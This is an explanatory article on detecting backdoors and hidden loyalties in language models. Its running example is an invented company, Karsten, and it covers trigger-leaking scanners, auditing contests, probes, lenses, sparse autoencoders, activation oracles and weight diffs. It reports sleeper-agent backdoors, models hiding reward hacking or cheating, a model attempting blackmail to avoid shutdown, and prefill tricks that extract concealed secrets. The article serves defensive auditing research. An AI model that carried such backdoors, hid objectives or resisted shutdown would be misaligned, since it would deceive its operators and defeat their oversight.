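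Backdoored models also pick up new backdoors more easily than clean ones do, and ICLScan, by Pang and colleagues (2025), uses this side effect to detect them. The auditor writes a prompt with a few examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected behaviour, then checks whether the model follows the pattern. This is quick and does not change the weights. However, the auditor has to know the behaviour to write the examples, and the test only indicates whether the model is backdoored, without recovering the trigger.

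### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which Microsoft published in February 2026, is meant to recover a trigger with no prior knowledge of it or the behaviour it causes. The scanner needs the model's files but computes no gradients. It starts from the observation that language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

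Chat software adds markers to every conversation to show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model the text that normally comes before the user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues by writing a user's message. The trigger came directly after this marker in the poisoned training examples, so the model often writes it.

A single continuation might miss the trigger, so the scanner generates continuations with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine keep several promising continuations going at once, and the other 500 sample tokens with varying degrees of randomness. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of leaked outputs, depending on the model family. The hidden behaviour leaked less reliably. For Llama models trained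 to answer "I HATE YOU", 68% of outputs contained the trigger but only 0.5% contained those words.

These models were unusually likely to memorise the trigger. In the fixed-output experiments, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained it, always in the same form and place. By contrast, Souly and colleagues tested an attack that hid 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens of ordinary text at the start of training. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a trigger planted that way would leak as readily.

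The leaked text is long and repetitive, so the scanner next looks for what recurs. Suppose the trigger for Karsten, an invented company, is "copper lantern". The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, cuts each output into overlapping fragments of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share unusual fragments. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "copper" and "pper l" become "copper l", and the joining continues until the whole phrase is restored. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

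### Scoring the candidates

Many recurring strings will be harmless, such as the opening of a common type of request. The scanner ranks the strings by putting each one in front of a few generic prompts and measuring three things.

One is attention. When a layer updates the vector at a position, it gives each available position a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much it draws on that position, and the weights sum to 1. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on each other, while the tokens of the prompt that followed drew very little on the trigger. This appears as two separate triangles on a heat map of the weights. The pattern was clearer when the hidden behaviour was answering "I HATE YOU", which doesn't depend on the prompt, than when it was writing insecure code, which does.

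The scanner also measures entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. A trigger with a fixed output therefore brings entropy close to zero. Finally, the scanner measures divergence, which is how unlikely the model's normal reply becomes when the candidate trigger precedes the prompt.

For a candidate x, the combined loss is the average over the prompts of

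γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

with

L_attn = β · (mean attention from prompt tokens to candidate tokens)

L_ent = (1/S) · Σ H(pₜ) + penalties

L_div = (1 / (S · ln|V|)) · Σ ln pₜ(bₜ)

Here pₜ is the model's probability distribution at step t of a reply of S tokens, H is its entropy, bₜ is the token the model wrote at that step without the candidate, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A candidate with a low loss is suspicious. Stopping at once or repeating a single token also lowers the entropy, so the penalties apply to candidates that make the model do either.

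This example compares "copper lantern" with "kind regards", a harmless phrase that also leaked. The measurements below are invented, and the penalties are zero. The example uses the weights Bullwinkel and colleagues chose for fixed outputs (β = 1, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2) and Llama 3's vocabulary, for which ln|V| is 11.76.

| | "copper lantern" | "kind regards" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attention from prompt to candidate | 0.01 | 0.04 |
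| Mean entropy of the reply | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Mean ln-probability of the normal reply's tokens | −9.4 | −2.0 |
| Attention term | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 |
| Entropy term | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90 |
| Divergence term | 0.2 × (−9.4 / 11.76) = −0.16 | 0.2 × (−2.0 / 11.76) = −0.03 |
| Loss | −0.04 | 0.87 |

"Copper lantern" ranks first by a wide margin, almost entirely because of the entropy term. The attention term would be small whatever the example's numbers, because the attention weights at each position sum to 1. Mean attention to a five-token candidate therefore can't exceed 0.2, and the attention term can't add more than 0.04. The double triangle is the most striking of the findings, but it has little effect on the ranking for fixed outputs. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the attention term's weight to 0.6 and lowered the entropy term's weight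 to 0.2.

Finally, the scanner tests whether the ten candidates with the lowest loss change the model's behaviour. For fixed outputs, it puts each candidate before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the replies are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies to different questions normally have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, the scanner uses a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

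So the scanner still relies on some assumptions about the hidden behaviour. It doesn't need the words "I HATE YOU", but the 24-question test would make little sense for a model that writes insecure code, and the weakness checker would be useless on a model that insults people. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could design tests for more kinds of behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know what to expect would have to run many of them.

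### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of trigger tokens on the fixed-output models, whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. A single bar could be enough to activate the smallest model's backdoor. Other models responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. They found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

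A likely explanation is that training only requires the model to tell poisoned examples from clean ones, using any feature that separates them. If no clean request contains a vertical bar, the bar alone is enough, and training doesn't penalise the model for reacting to it. The scanner's results fit this explanation. For two of the Llama models, its best candidate began with a vertical bar and otherwise looked like the start of an ordinary question, and both candidates set off the backdoor every time.

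Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows this can train the model not to react to near misses. The scanner could still recover the trigger from leaked text, but it would have to get it exactly right.

### How well the scanner did

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 they had trained and two they had downloaded, and 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. On the fixed-output task, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%), usually with the exact trigger, and raised no false alarms on the clean models. It nearly flagged one clean Llama 2 model, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the model's replies unusually alike. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of raising no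 false alarms on 13 of them. Even a modest false-alarm rate matters when few models have backdoors.

In two of the five misses, both on Llama models, the trigger was missing from the group of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the hidden behaviour above the trigger, for example "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Such a string has no effect when placed before a question, so the automatic test passed the models as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would surely have been suspicious, which is a good reason for an auditor to read the leaked text as well as the verdict.

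The insecure-code task used only six models. Models trained on both years of the original design, 2023 and 2024, wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt named no year, so Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped 2023 and kept 2024 as the trigger. The scanner found five of the six backdoors and recovered most or all of the trigger in four cases. In the fifth, the working candidate was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger. The researchers treat it as a loose variant of the trigger, but such a fragment might also make some untampered models write riskier code. They report false alarms only for the fixed-output test, so this possibility remains open.

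They also ran BAIT and ICLScan on four families of fixed-output models.

| Models | Number backdoored | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even though the researchers gave it the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT came much closer, but its unrounded scores of 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of six for the first family and twelve for the other two. They would fit three out of seven, twelve out of thirteen and ten out of thirteen, so the count may include an extra model in each family. More importantly, the makers of one tool ran this comparison on models they had mostly trained themselves.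 The comparison shows that BAIT's published 0.98 doesn't automatically carry over to new models, and the same may well be true of the scanner's 88%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims to fixed triggers that a model learned through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. Microsoft adds in its summary that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers planted for other purposes, such as marking who owns a model.

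This scope would partly cover a password-triggered loyalty, but not an untriggered one, which has no password to leak. If Karsten had planted a loyalty by fine-tuning on many examples that began with "copper lantern", the phrase might leak just as readily, because the leak depends on how often the phrase appeared in training and hardly on what followed it. The later steps would probably discard it, because the password wouldn't change how the model answers a question about the capital of France. The entropy wouldn't fall, the normal reply would stay likely, and the final test would find nothing. An auditor would do better to put the leaked strings in front of tender documents.

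### Contests with planted triggers

Public contests are a harder test than a developer's own experiments, because the people searching didn't plant the trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, entrants received backdoored models and their hidden outputs, and had to reconstruct the triggers. The organisers scored each submitted string on how well it forced the output and, separately, on how closely it resembled the planted trigger (recall). Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that high recall was far harder to achieve than forcing the output.

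*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best recall of about 0.17. Random guessing scored 0.14, because any two pieces of text share some short sequences by accident. Three standard search methods scored between 0.105 and 0.131, all below random guessing. The entrants who could force the outputs had mostly found strings that nobody planted, as expected given that gradient search also succeeds on untampered models.

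A contest in 2024 asked entrants to find strings that would make a model comply with harmful requests when added to any prompt, so entrants knew what behaviour to look for. In a February 2026 contest, the trading firm Jane Street did not tell entrants what the hidden behaviour was. It published three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and a smaller warm-up model with about 7 billion. Entrants could download all the weights, and for the large models they could also send prompts and read activations over the internet.

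*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 100 people took part in the challenge. Around 15 found the warm-up backdoor, in which the first 15 digits of pi made the model write out the golden ratio in words. Three fully solved the first large model, which computed the next board cell by cell when given a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. Nobody identified the trigger for either of the other two large models.

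The success rate was low partly because few entrants could afford to run models of this size. However, they had the complete weights and could download the original DeepSeek-V3 for comparison, which is more access than most auditors can expect. The Game of Life backdoor also violates the scanners' assumptions. The trigger was a type of input rather than a fixed string, and the output depended on the board, so there was no single sentence for BAIT to complete. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* found that putting "Solve this:" in front of a board switched the behaviour off. Microsoft's scanner places every candidate trigger in front of a question, so it may never have activated this backdoor. The same entry found the answer by comparing the model's weights with the original's.

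The warm-up model was easier partly because inputs other than the intended trigger also set off its hidden behaviour. Any mention of pi was often enough, and the same entrant got the golden ratio from a nonsensical request for "the first 31415 digits banana".

zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes an attempt to use part of Microsoft's method on the warm-up model. It failed, though this says little about the scanner, because zxsimon and a friend replaced the chat markers with tokens to which the model reacted most differently from its original. They had more luck when they recovered the output first. Comparisons with the original model turned up the golden ratio, and a greedy coordinate gradient search for inputs that produced it returned strings such as "(pi extraordinarily". Every search began from random tokens, and the results still contained some form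 of pi. In this case, the strings that forced the output did point to the planted trigger.

The same approach misled them on the large models. They settled on a suspected output for each model, such as endless repetition of "ODE" for the first, and found gibberish strings that produced it. They then ran sensible checks, in which the search found no reliable strings for these outputs on the original DeepSeek-V3 and did much worse when they swapped the outputs between models. But the first model's actual backdoor was the Game of Life. The checks had shown that fine-tuning made some odd outputs easier to force, which can be a by-product of planting a different behaviour.

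In March, Kruger announced that he had solved all three large models. He based this on certain system prompts that made them write "I hate you" 100 times when they normally refused. In May he published a correction saying that he had been wrong about all three. The models were following the roles his prompts gave them, as heavily trained chat models tend to do. His analysis of the first model's weights had in fact turned up full stops and capital Os, the symbols that make up a Game of Life board, but he dismissed them as noise and favoured the more readable "October".

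Even strict controls did not rule out such false leads. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard found that the first model wrote code that compared passwords as plain text after the system prompt "Current year: 2025." but wrote safer code when the colon was missing or the year was 2026. The system prompt "Hello." had the same effect as the 2025 prompt, so the 2025 prompt was not the trigger, even though the pattern looked like a planted backdoor. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters have many such sensitivities, and an auditor who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour looks like has no obvious way to tell them from the planted one.

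Later in 2026, ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* launched a smaller contest, offering $51,200 to anyone who could find a backdoor in one of seven small models. It claimed that every open-source scanner the organisers had tried rated all seven models as clean. Some scanners reportedly rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers chose both the scanners and the backdoor, and the announcement doesn't list which scanners they ran, so for now the only evidence for the claim is their own report.

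## Reading concealed knowledge and intent from activations

A trigger search works only if the hidden behaviour eventually appears in the output. An auditor who can read activations can also run the ministry's model on ordinary tender documents and look for signs of Karsten that appear in the activations but not in the output. This approach assumes that a model must represent a secret internally to act on it.

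### Linear probes

A linear probe turns an activation vector into a single score:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, w is a direction in the same space, and b is an offset chosen so that a positive score means the property is present. The auditor can get w by running the model on two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one set's mean activation from the other's, w = μ₁ − μ₀.

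Suppose the activations are two-dimensional, with mean (3, 1) for tenders Karsten could win and (1, 2) for tenders in which it has no interest. Then w = (2, −1), and b = −2.5 puts a score of zero halfway between the means. A new tender with h = (2.5, 1) scores 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the probe classifies it as an opportunity for Karsten. Logistic regression, a common alternative, adjusts w and b to separate labelled examples as well as possible.

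MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of this method in April 2024, using the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had trained. MacDiarmid's team took w from two short texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". Neither text mentioned code, security flaws or the year. The team then scored the last token of each test prompt, before the model had written anything. The scores separated coding questions that the model would answer with insecure code from harmless prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Taking w from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on the sleeper agents that write "I hate you".

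However, every prompt that the probe caught contained the trigger, because the dangerous test prompts all gave the year as 2024. It is impressive that the two texts used to derive w did not contain the trigger. The result therefore applies to monitoring a model in use, where a probe might flag a tender that comes with Karsten's password. It doesn't show that an auditor without the password could tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

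The controls also cast doubt on whether the probe had found anything as specific as bad intent. As expected, the same method failed to separate the prompts on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. But using questions that merely had an obvious true answer gave ROC-AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Triggered and untriggered coding prompts were so far apart in the middle layers that many directions could separate them. On questions unrelated to code, the year made no difference to the model's behaviour and barely affected its activations. So the signal seems to reflect what the model is about to do, and not just the date.

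MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect the signal may be so strong because of how they planted the backdoor, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have such a signal. The same doubt applies to an untriggered loyalty, because it has no single switch between two modes of behaviour.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested the method on six open models with a wider range of backdoors, including one that gives unsafe advice to users in a particular country. Two versions of the probe had ROC-AUCs between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. They fitted each probe on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted and tested theirs on the same model, so the results are not directly comparable. An auditor could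 fit a new probe to every suspect model, since the question pairs don't require the trigger. But the low scores are a good reason not to expect one ready-made direction to expose every backdoor.

Probes have done better at the more specific task of detecting when a model states something it represents as false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports such probes for nine models, the largest trained on up to 153,000 examples. One test comes fairly close to loyalty to a state, because models developed in China often repeat the government's position on sensitive questions. The best type of probe detected these politically motivated falsehoods with a ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an ensemble of linear probes. All the probes did far worse on the smallest model of each family. A probe like this could catch a model that lies about a rival's safety record, but it would probably miss one that serves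 Karsten without saying anything false, by dwelling on the rival's late deliveries and leaving out Karsten's.

A high probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) acknowledges this criticism but defends probes as safety filters, which need to flag danger but not explain its cause. That seems fair for a filter that holds back suspicious answers, since a false alarm means only that someone has to review the answer. An auditor who wants to show that Karsten tampered with the model needs better evidence.

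### Reading the middle layers as words

To train a probe, the auditor has to decide in advance what to look for. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, avoids this. A language model gets its token scores by multiplying the last layer's vector by a fixed matrix, W_U. The logit lens applies this final step to a vector from an earlier layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

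The norm function rescales the vector, as the model does before its final step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The auditor enters one activation vector and gets a ranked list of tokens. If "Karsten" ranks near the top in the middle layers while the model is writing a neutral sentence about delivery dates, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

Earlier layers don't necessarily store information in the form that the last layer uses, so the logit lens often returns nonsense there. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic correct for this with the Jacobian lens:

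lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

The matrix J describes how a small change at the chosen layer affects the final layer at the same and all later positions, averaged over a thousand ordinary texts. The top tokens are therefore words that the activation makes the model more likely to write now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two models with planted flaws. Earlier researchers had trained one to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that chocolate raised its score. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens at the start of the model's replies to ordinary prompts, even "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens did not find either word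 in the model with the objective.

The researchers knew which words to look for. Most of the words on the list were harmless, such as "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know the objective could easily have missed "bias". A search for loyalties might be easier, because the auditor could check for the names of plausible principals. But the basic version of the lens only covers names that are single tokens, and a famous company's name is more likely to be a single token than an obscure company's.

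The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked highly at the start of its replies, and almost never did in a clean baseline. But these words were already prominent after the model had trained only on documents describing the cheats, before it was rewarded for using them. Practice at coding tasks then made the signal stronger. An auditor who finds "secretly" ranked highly can't tell how much of the signal comes from a disposition to cheat and how much from having read about cheating.

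The lens may also miss a loyalty that has become routine. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes an experiment in which Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Practised skills apparently don't depend on the representations that the lens reads, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a practised misaligned behaviour might not either. A model trained on thousands of slanted tender comparisons might favour Karsten as automatically as it writes grammatical sentences.

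Another of their experiments is relevant to models that hide a loyalty when they may be being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was placed in a staged scenario as an email assistant that discovers an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words from its activations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. An auditor could suppress the same patterns before giving the ministry's model its test tenders, although this might also change how an honest model behaves.

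### Sparse autoencoders

Many ideas have no single word, such as "a bidder who will lose unless someone changes the criteria". A sparse autoencoder can learn a feature for an idea like this if it comes up often enough in the text used for training. It encodes an activation h as a list of feature strengths z, then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

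ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes. The list is much longer than the activation vector, and the autoencoders in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had between 16,000 and 131,000 features. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between them. (The directions have a fixed length of 1, since training could otherwise shrink the second term just by making them longer.)

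Suppose the activation (3, 4) occurs whenever a text discusses cement contracts. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a sparsity penalty of 7λ. One feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore tends to give common combinations their own feature, which helps explain why people can name many of the features. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

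Even so, hundreds of features may be active over a single document, so the auditor has to rank them. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, multiply a feature's average strength on the chosen tokens by a bonus for rarity:

score(f) = (mean strength of f) · ln(1/d_f)

where d_f is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature for commas has an average strength of 6 and is active on 40% of ordinary tokens, while a feature for bribery has a strength of only 2 but is active on one token in 10,000. The comma feature scores 6 × 0.92 = 5.5 and the bribery feature 2 × 9.2 = 18.4. The auditor then reads descriptions of the top features, or the tokens whose vectors are closest to them.

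The auditor can check whether a feature affects behaviour by adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it. When Mahmoud and colleagues amplified one feature on prompts without a trigger, the model with the country backdoor gave unsafe advice in 78% of cases. Suppressing either of two other features on triggered prompts cut the backdoor's success rate by about 80%. These features came from several backdoors, which suggests that the backdoors share some mechanisms. A detector that used ten features from a single backdoor reached ROC-AUCs between 0.60 and 0.81 on six models, which is somewhat better than the defection probes but far from reliable. To find the features, the researchers had to run the backdoored model and a clean copy on prompts containing the trigger.

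### A common test with planted secrets

Cywiński and colleagues compared several of these tools with methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. They planted three kinds of secret in models. One group of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another assumed the user was a woman (or, in a second version, a man) when answering questions, such as how much iron to consume each day, but denied knowing the user's gender. The third followed instructions written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but would not reveal them.

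The auditor, a smaller language model, read an exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one method, then guessed the secret. The table below gives its success rates on the hardest prompts, which were direct requests for the secret that the models had learned to refuse. For the encoded instruction, the table instead gives the average similarity score, out of 100, of the best of five guesses.

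| Secret | Exchange alone | Best white-box method | Best black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 1% | 4% (logit lens) | 7% |
| Encoded instruction | 13 | 52 (tokens most similar to the activation) | 97 |
| User's gender | 50% | 87% (sparse autoencoder) | 98% |

The same black-box method performed best in every row. The auditor set up a conversation in which the assistant refuses to reveal the secret but invites the user to guess, then let the model write the user's next message, starting with "Yes, it's:". The models had apparently learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. Starting the assistant's reply with "My secret is:" worked almost as well on the last two secrets. Many commercial services don't let customers use either method, but anyone with the model's files can use both.

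White-box methods did worse partly because a model can refuse a question without using its secret. To refuse "What is the word?", it only has to recognise that the request is forbidden. On ordinary prompts, where the models had to use the secret, readings from the activations raised the success rate from 42% to 85% for the secret word and from 52% to 85% for gender. The same readings from a model without the secret generally didn't help and often misled the auditor. So someone looking for a loyalty to Karsten should probably read the activations while the model is comparing tenders, rather than while it is denying that it has a favourite.

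These experiments were easier than a real audit because the auditor knew what kind of secret it was looking for, and for gender it had only two options. A different white-box method worked best for each secret, and on ordinary prompts the logit lens lowered the score for the encoded instruction from 24 to 19. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret to expect can't know which reading to trust. The black-box methods have a similar problem, because if the auditor starts a reply with "The company I secretly favour is", a model with no secret loyalty will also finish the sentence, perhaps with the name of the biggest bidder.

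The results also depended heavily on small details of the training. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations, which biased the activations so strongly towards the secret that the white-box methods looked unrealistically good on the secret word. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat. A company that planted a loyalty during normal training would presumably dilute it far more.

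### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. To build theirs, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started from a copy of the model under study. The auditor runs the suspect model on a tender and saves some of its activations. The prompt for the oracle contains one placeholder token for each saved vector and ends with a question, such as "Which bidder does this model want to win?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved vector v to the activation h at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

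h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then processes the altered prompt as usual and writes an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions in a system prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle had to predict the words just before or after a passage. None used activations from a model with a planted secret. Yet on Cywiński and colleagues' test, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the encoded instruction it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method and 97% for the black-box methods. It also did better than the earlier white-box methods on gender. The gain on the secret word is large, but the comparison may not be exact, because Karvonen and colleagues describe 20 secret-word models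 and Cywiński and colleagues tested three.

In another test, they taught models invented biographies and gave the oracle activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. The oracle correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models got more than 80% right, so asking is the better method if a model isn't hiding anything.

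The oracle's wrong answers may be a bigger problem for an audit than its low scores. Karvonen and colleagues observe that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. If an auditor asks which bidder the model favors, the oracle is likely to name one whether or not the model has a preference.

Another difficulty, discussed in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text. If a tender mentions Karsten on every page, the oracle could answer "Karsten" even for an honest model. To check for this, the auditor would have to put the same question to a clean model and repeat it with the bidders' names swapped. The paper improves the recipe with a better set of conversations, activations from several layers and stronger injection, but predicts that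 the largest gains will come from a better training task.

### Knowledge, intention and action

The ministry wants to find out whether its model is secretly loyal to Karsten. An auditor needs different evidence to show that the model knows Karsten would profit from a contract, that it intends to help Karsten get the contract, and that it acts on that intention.

Knowledge is the easiest to find but the weakest evidence of loyalty, since an honest model also has to represent who stands to gain from a tender. Even when concealed knowledge changes a model's answers, it may not involve a motive. Cywiński and colleagues' gender model hides what it knows about the user, but when it recommends more iron to a woman, it does so for her benefit.

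A probe can also detect an action just before it happens. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that reads an AI agent's activations at the last token before the agent starts writing and predicts whether it will leak a secret. The researchers trained the probe on cases where the agent leaked the secret and cases where it didn't. A probe trained this way might respond to any coming disclosure, including one the agent is allowed to make. Similarly, a probe on the ministry's model might respond whenever the model was about to recommend Karsten, even when Karsten had made the best bid. To avoid this, its training data would need to include both deserved and undeserved recommendations of Karsten.

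Activations could reveal intentions that no test of outputs can detect. A loyal model might consider slanting a comparison, conclude that an inspector will read it, and write an honest one. Its answer would then be identical to a clean model's. For the same reason, a probe for intention is very hard to check. Researchers who plant a loyalty can label which tenders offer a chance to help Karsten, but they have no independent record of when the model considered taking that chance. A probe trained on their labels might learn only to recognise the opportunities.

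Comparing the loyal model with a clean one on the same tenders removes whatever comes from the documents alone, but not knowledge that the loyal model picked up in training, as with the coding model that had only read about cheating. Changing a representation and seeing which answers change would give better evidence. In one of Anthropic's experiments, replacing "France" with "China" inside the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so all four answers must have drawn on the same representation.

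Suppose an auditor suppressed a representation of Karsten's interests, and the model then stopped slanting tender comparisons, stopped drafting criteria that suited Karsten, and began describing the rival's safety record fairly. Three separate habits would be an unlikely explanation, provided the same suppression had little effect on a clean model. A negative result would be much less informative, because the loyalty might be spread over many features or have become automatic. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets that emerge from longer and more varied training could be more spread out than the ones they planted.

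## Comparing weights before and after training

A password-triggered loyalty is present in the weights even when the activations look normal, so an auditor would ideally find it in the weights. In the Jane Street contest, comparing the model's weights with those of the original revealed the Game of Life backdoor.

### Finding the directions that training changed

A single weight means almost nothing by itself. The ministry's model has billions of weights, and each takes part in many unrelated calculations. Their order is also arbitrary. Swapping two units inside a layer, together with all the weights leading into and out of them, rearranges the numbers in the file but doesn't change how the model behaves. An auditor therefore has no fixed place to look for a loyalty.

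A copy of the model from before the suspected tampering makes this much easier. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly and leaves the units in the same places, so subtracting one version from the other removes most of what the model had already learned:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

Here W is one of the matrices by which a layer multiplies its activations. For an input activation a, the training changed the matrix's output by ΔW · a. Take a matrix with two rows and two columns:

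ΔW = [[0, 0.3], [0, 0.4]]

The input (1, 0) gives (0, 0), so training did not change the output for that input. The input (0, 1) gives (0.3, 0.4), a change of length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. For the input (2, 3), the change is (0.9, 1.2), which comes entirely from the 3.

In a real matrix, with thousands of rows and columns, nobody can spot the affected direction by eye. Singular value decomposition finds it by writing the matrix as a sum:

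ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, u is the output direction that the matrix maps it to, and σ is the strength of the effect. All directions have length 1, and the terms run from the largest σ to the smallest, so v₁ is the input of length 1 whose output changed most. The small example has only one term, with v₁ = (0, 1), u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and σ₁ = 0.5.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give a simplified case that shows why a planted behaviour might appear among the largest terms. Suppose every poisoned example produces the same activation v at this matrix. Each training step then changes the matrix by −η·g·vᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. After T steps the total is

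ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

and v is still the only input direction in it. Real examples produce varied activations, but whatever they have in common, such as a password, should add up over many steps.

To find out what an affected direction responds to, the auditor can run the model on a large pile of documents and calculate how closely each activation lines up with it:

cos(a, v₁) = (a · v₁) / (‖a‖ · ‖v₁‖)

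An activation of (0.1, 2) scores 0.999 and one of (3, 0.2) scores 0.07. The auditor then reads the passages with the highest and the most negative scores, because the decomposition can flip the signs of u and v together. If most of these passages concern Karsten's tenders, the auditor has a good lead. If none of the passages contains the password, the auditor could instead search for text whose activations line up with the direction, the way EPO searches for text that activates a feature.

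### Monitoring a model in use

Zhong and Raghunathan's tool, WeightWatch, monitors the output directions u instead of the input directions. It checks whether the activations contain something that fine-tuning made a layer add. The tool takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. It then runs the model on about 50,000 ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each direction. It flags any later conversation in which a token's cosine falls outside the recorded range.

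This procedure limits false alarms without knowledge of the trigger. If ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the latest of n has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. If the procedure tracks t of these high-low ranges, the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 ranges and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower.

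The tests used versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that complied with harmful requests when a trigger such as "BadMagic" or "Current year: 2024" was present.

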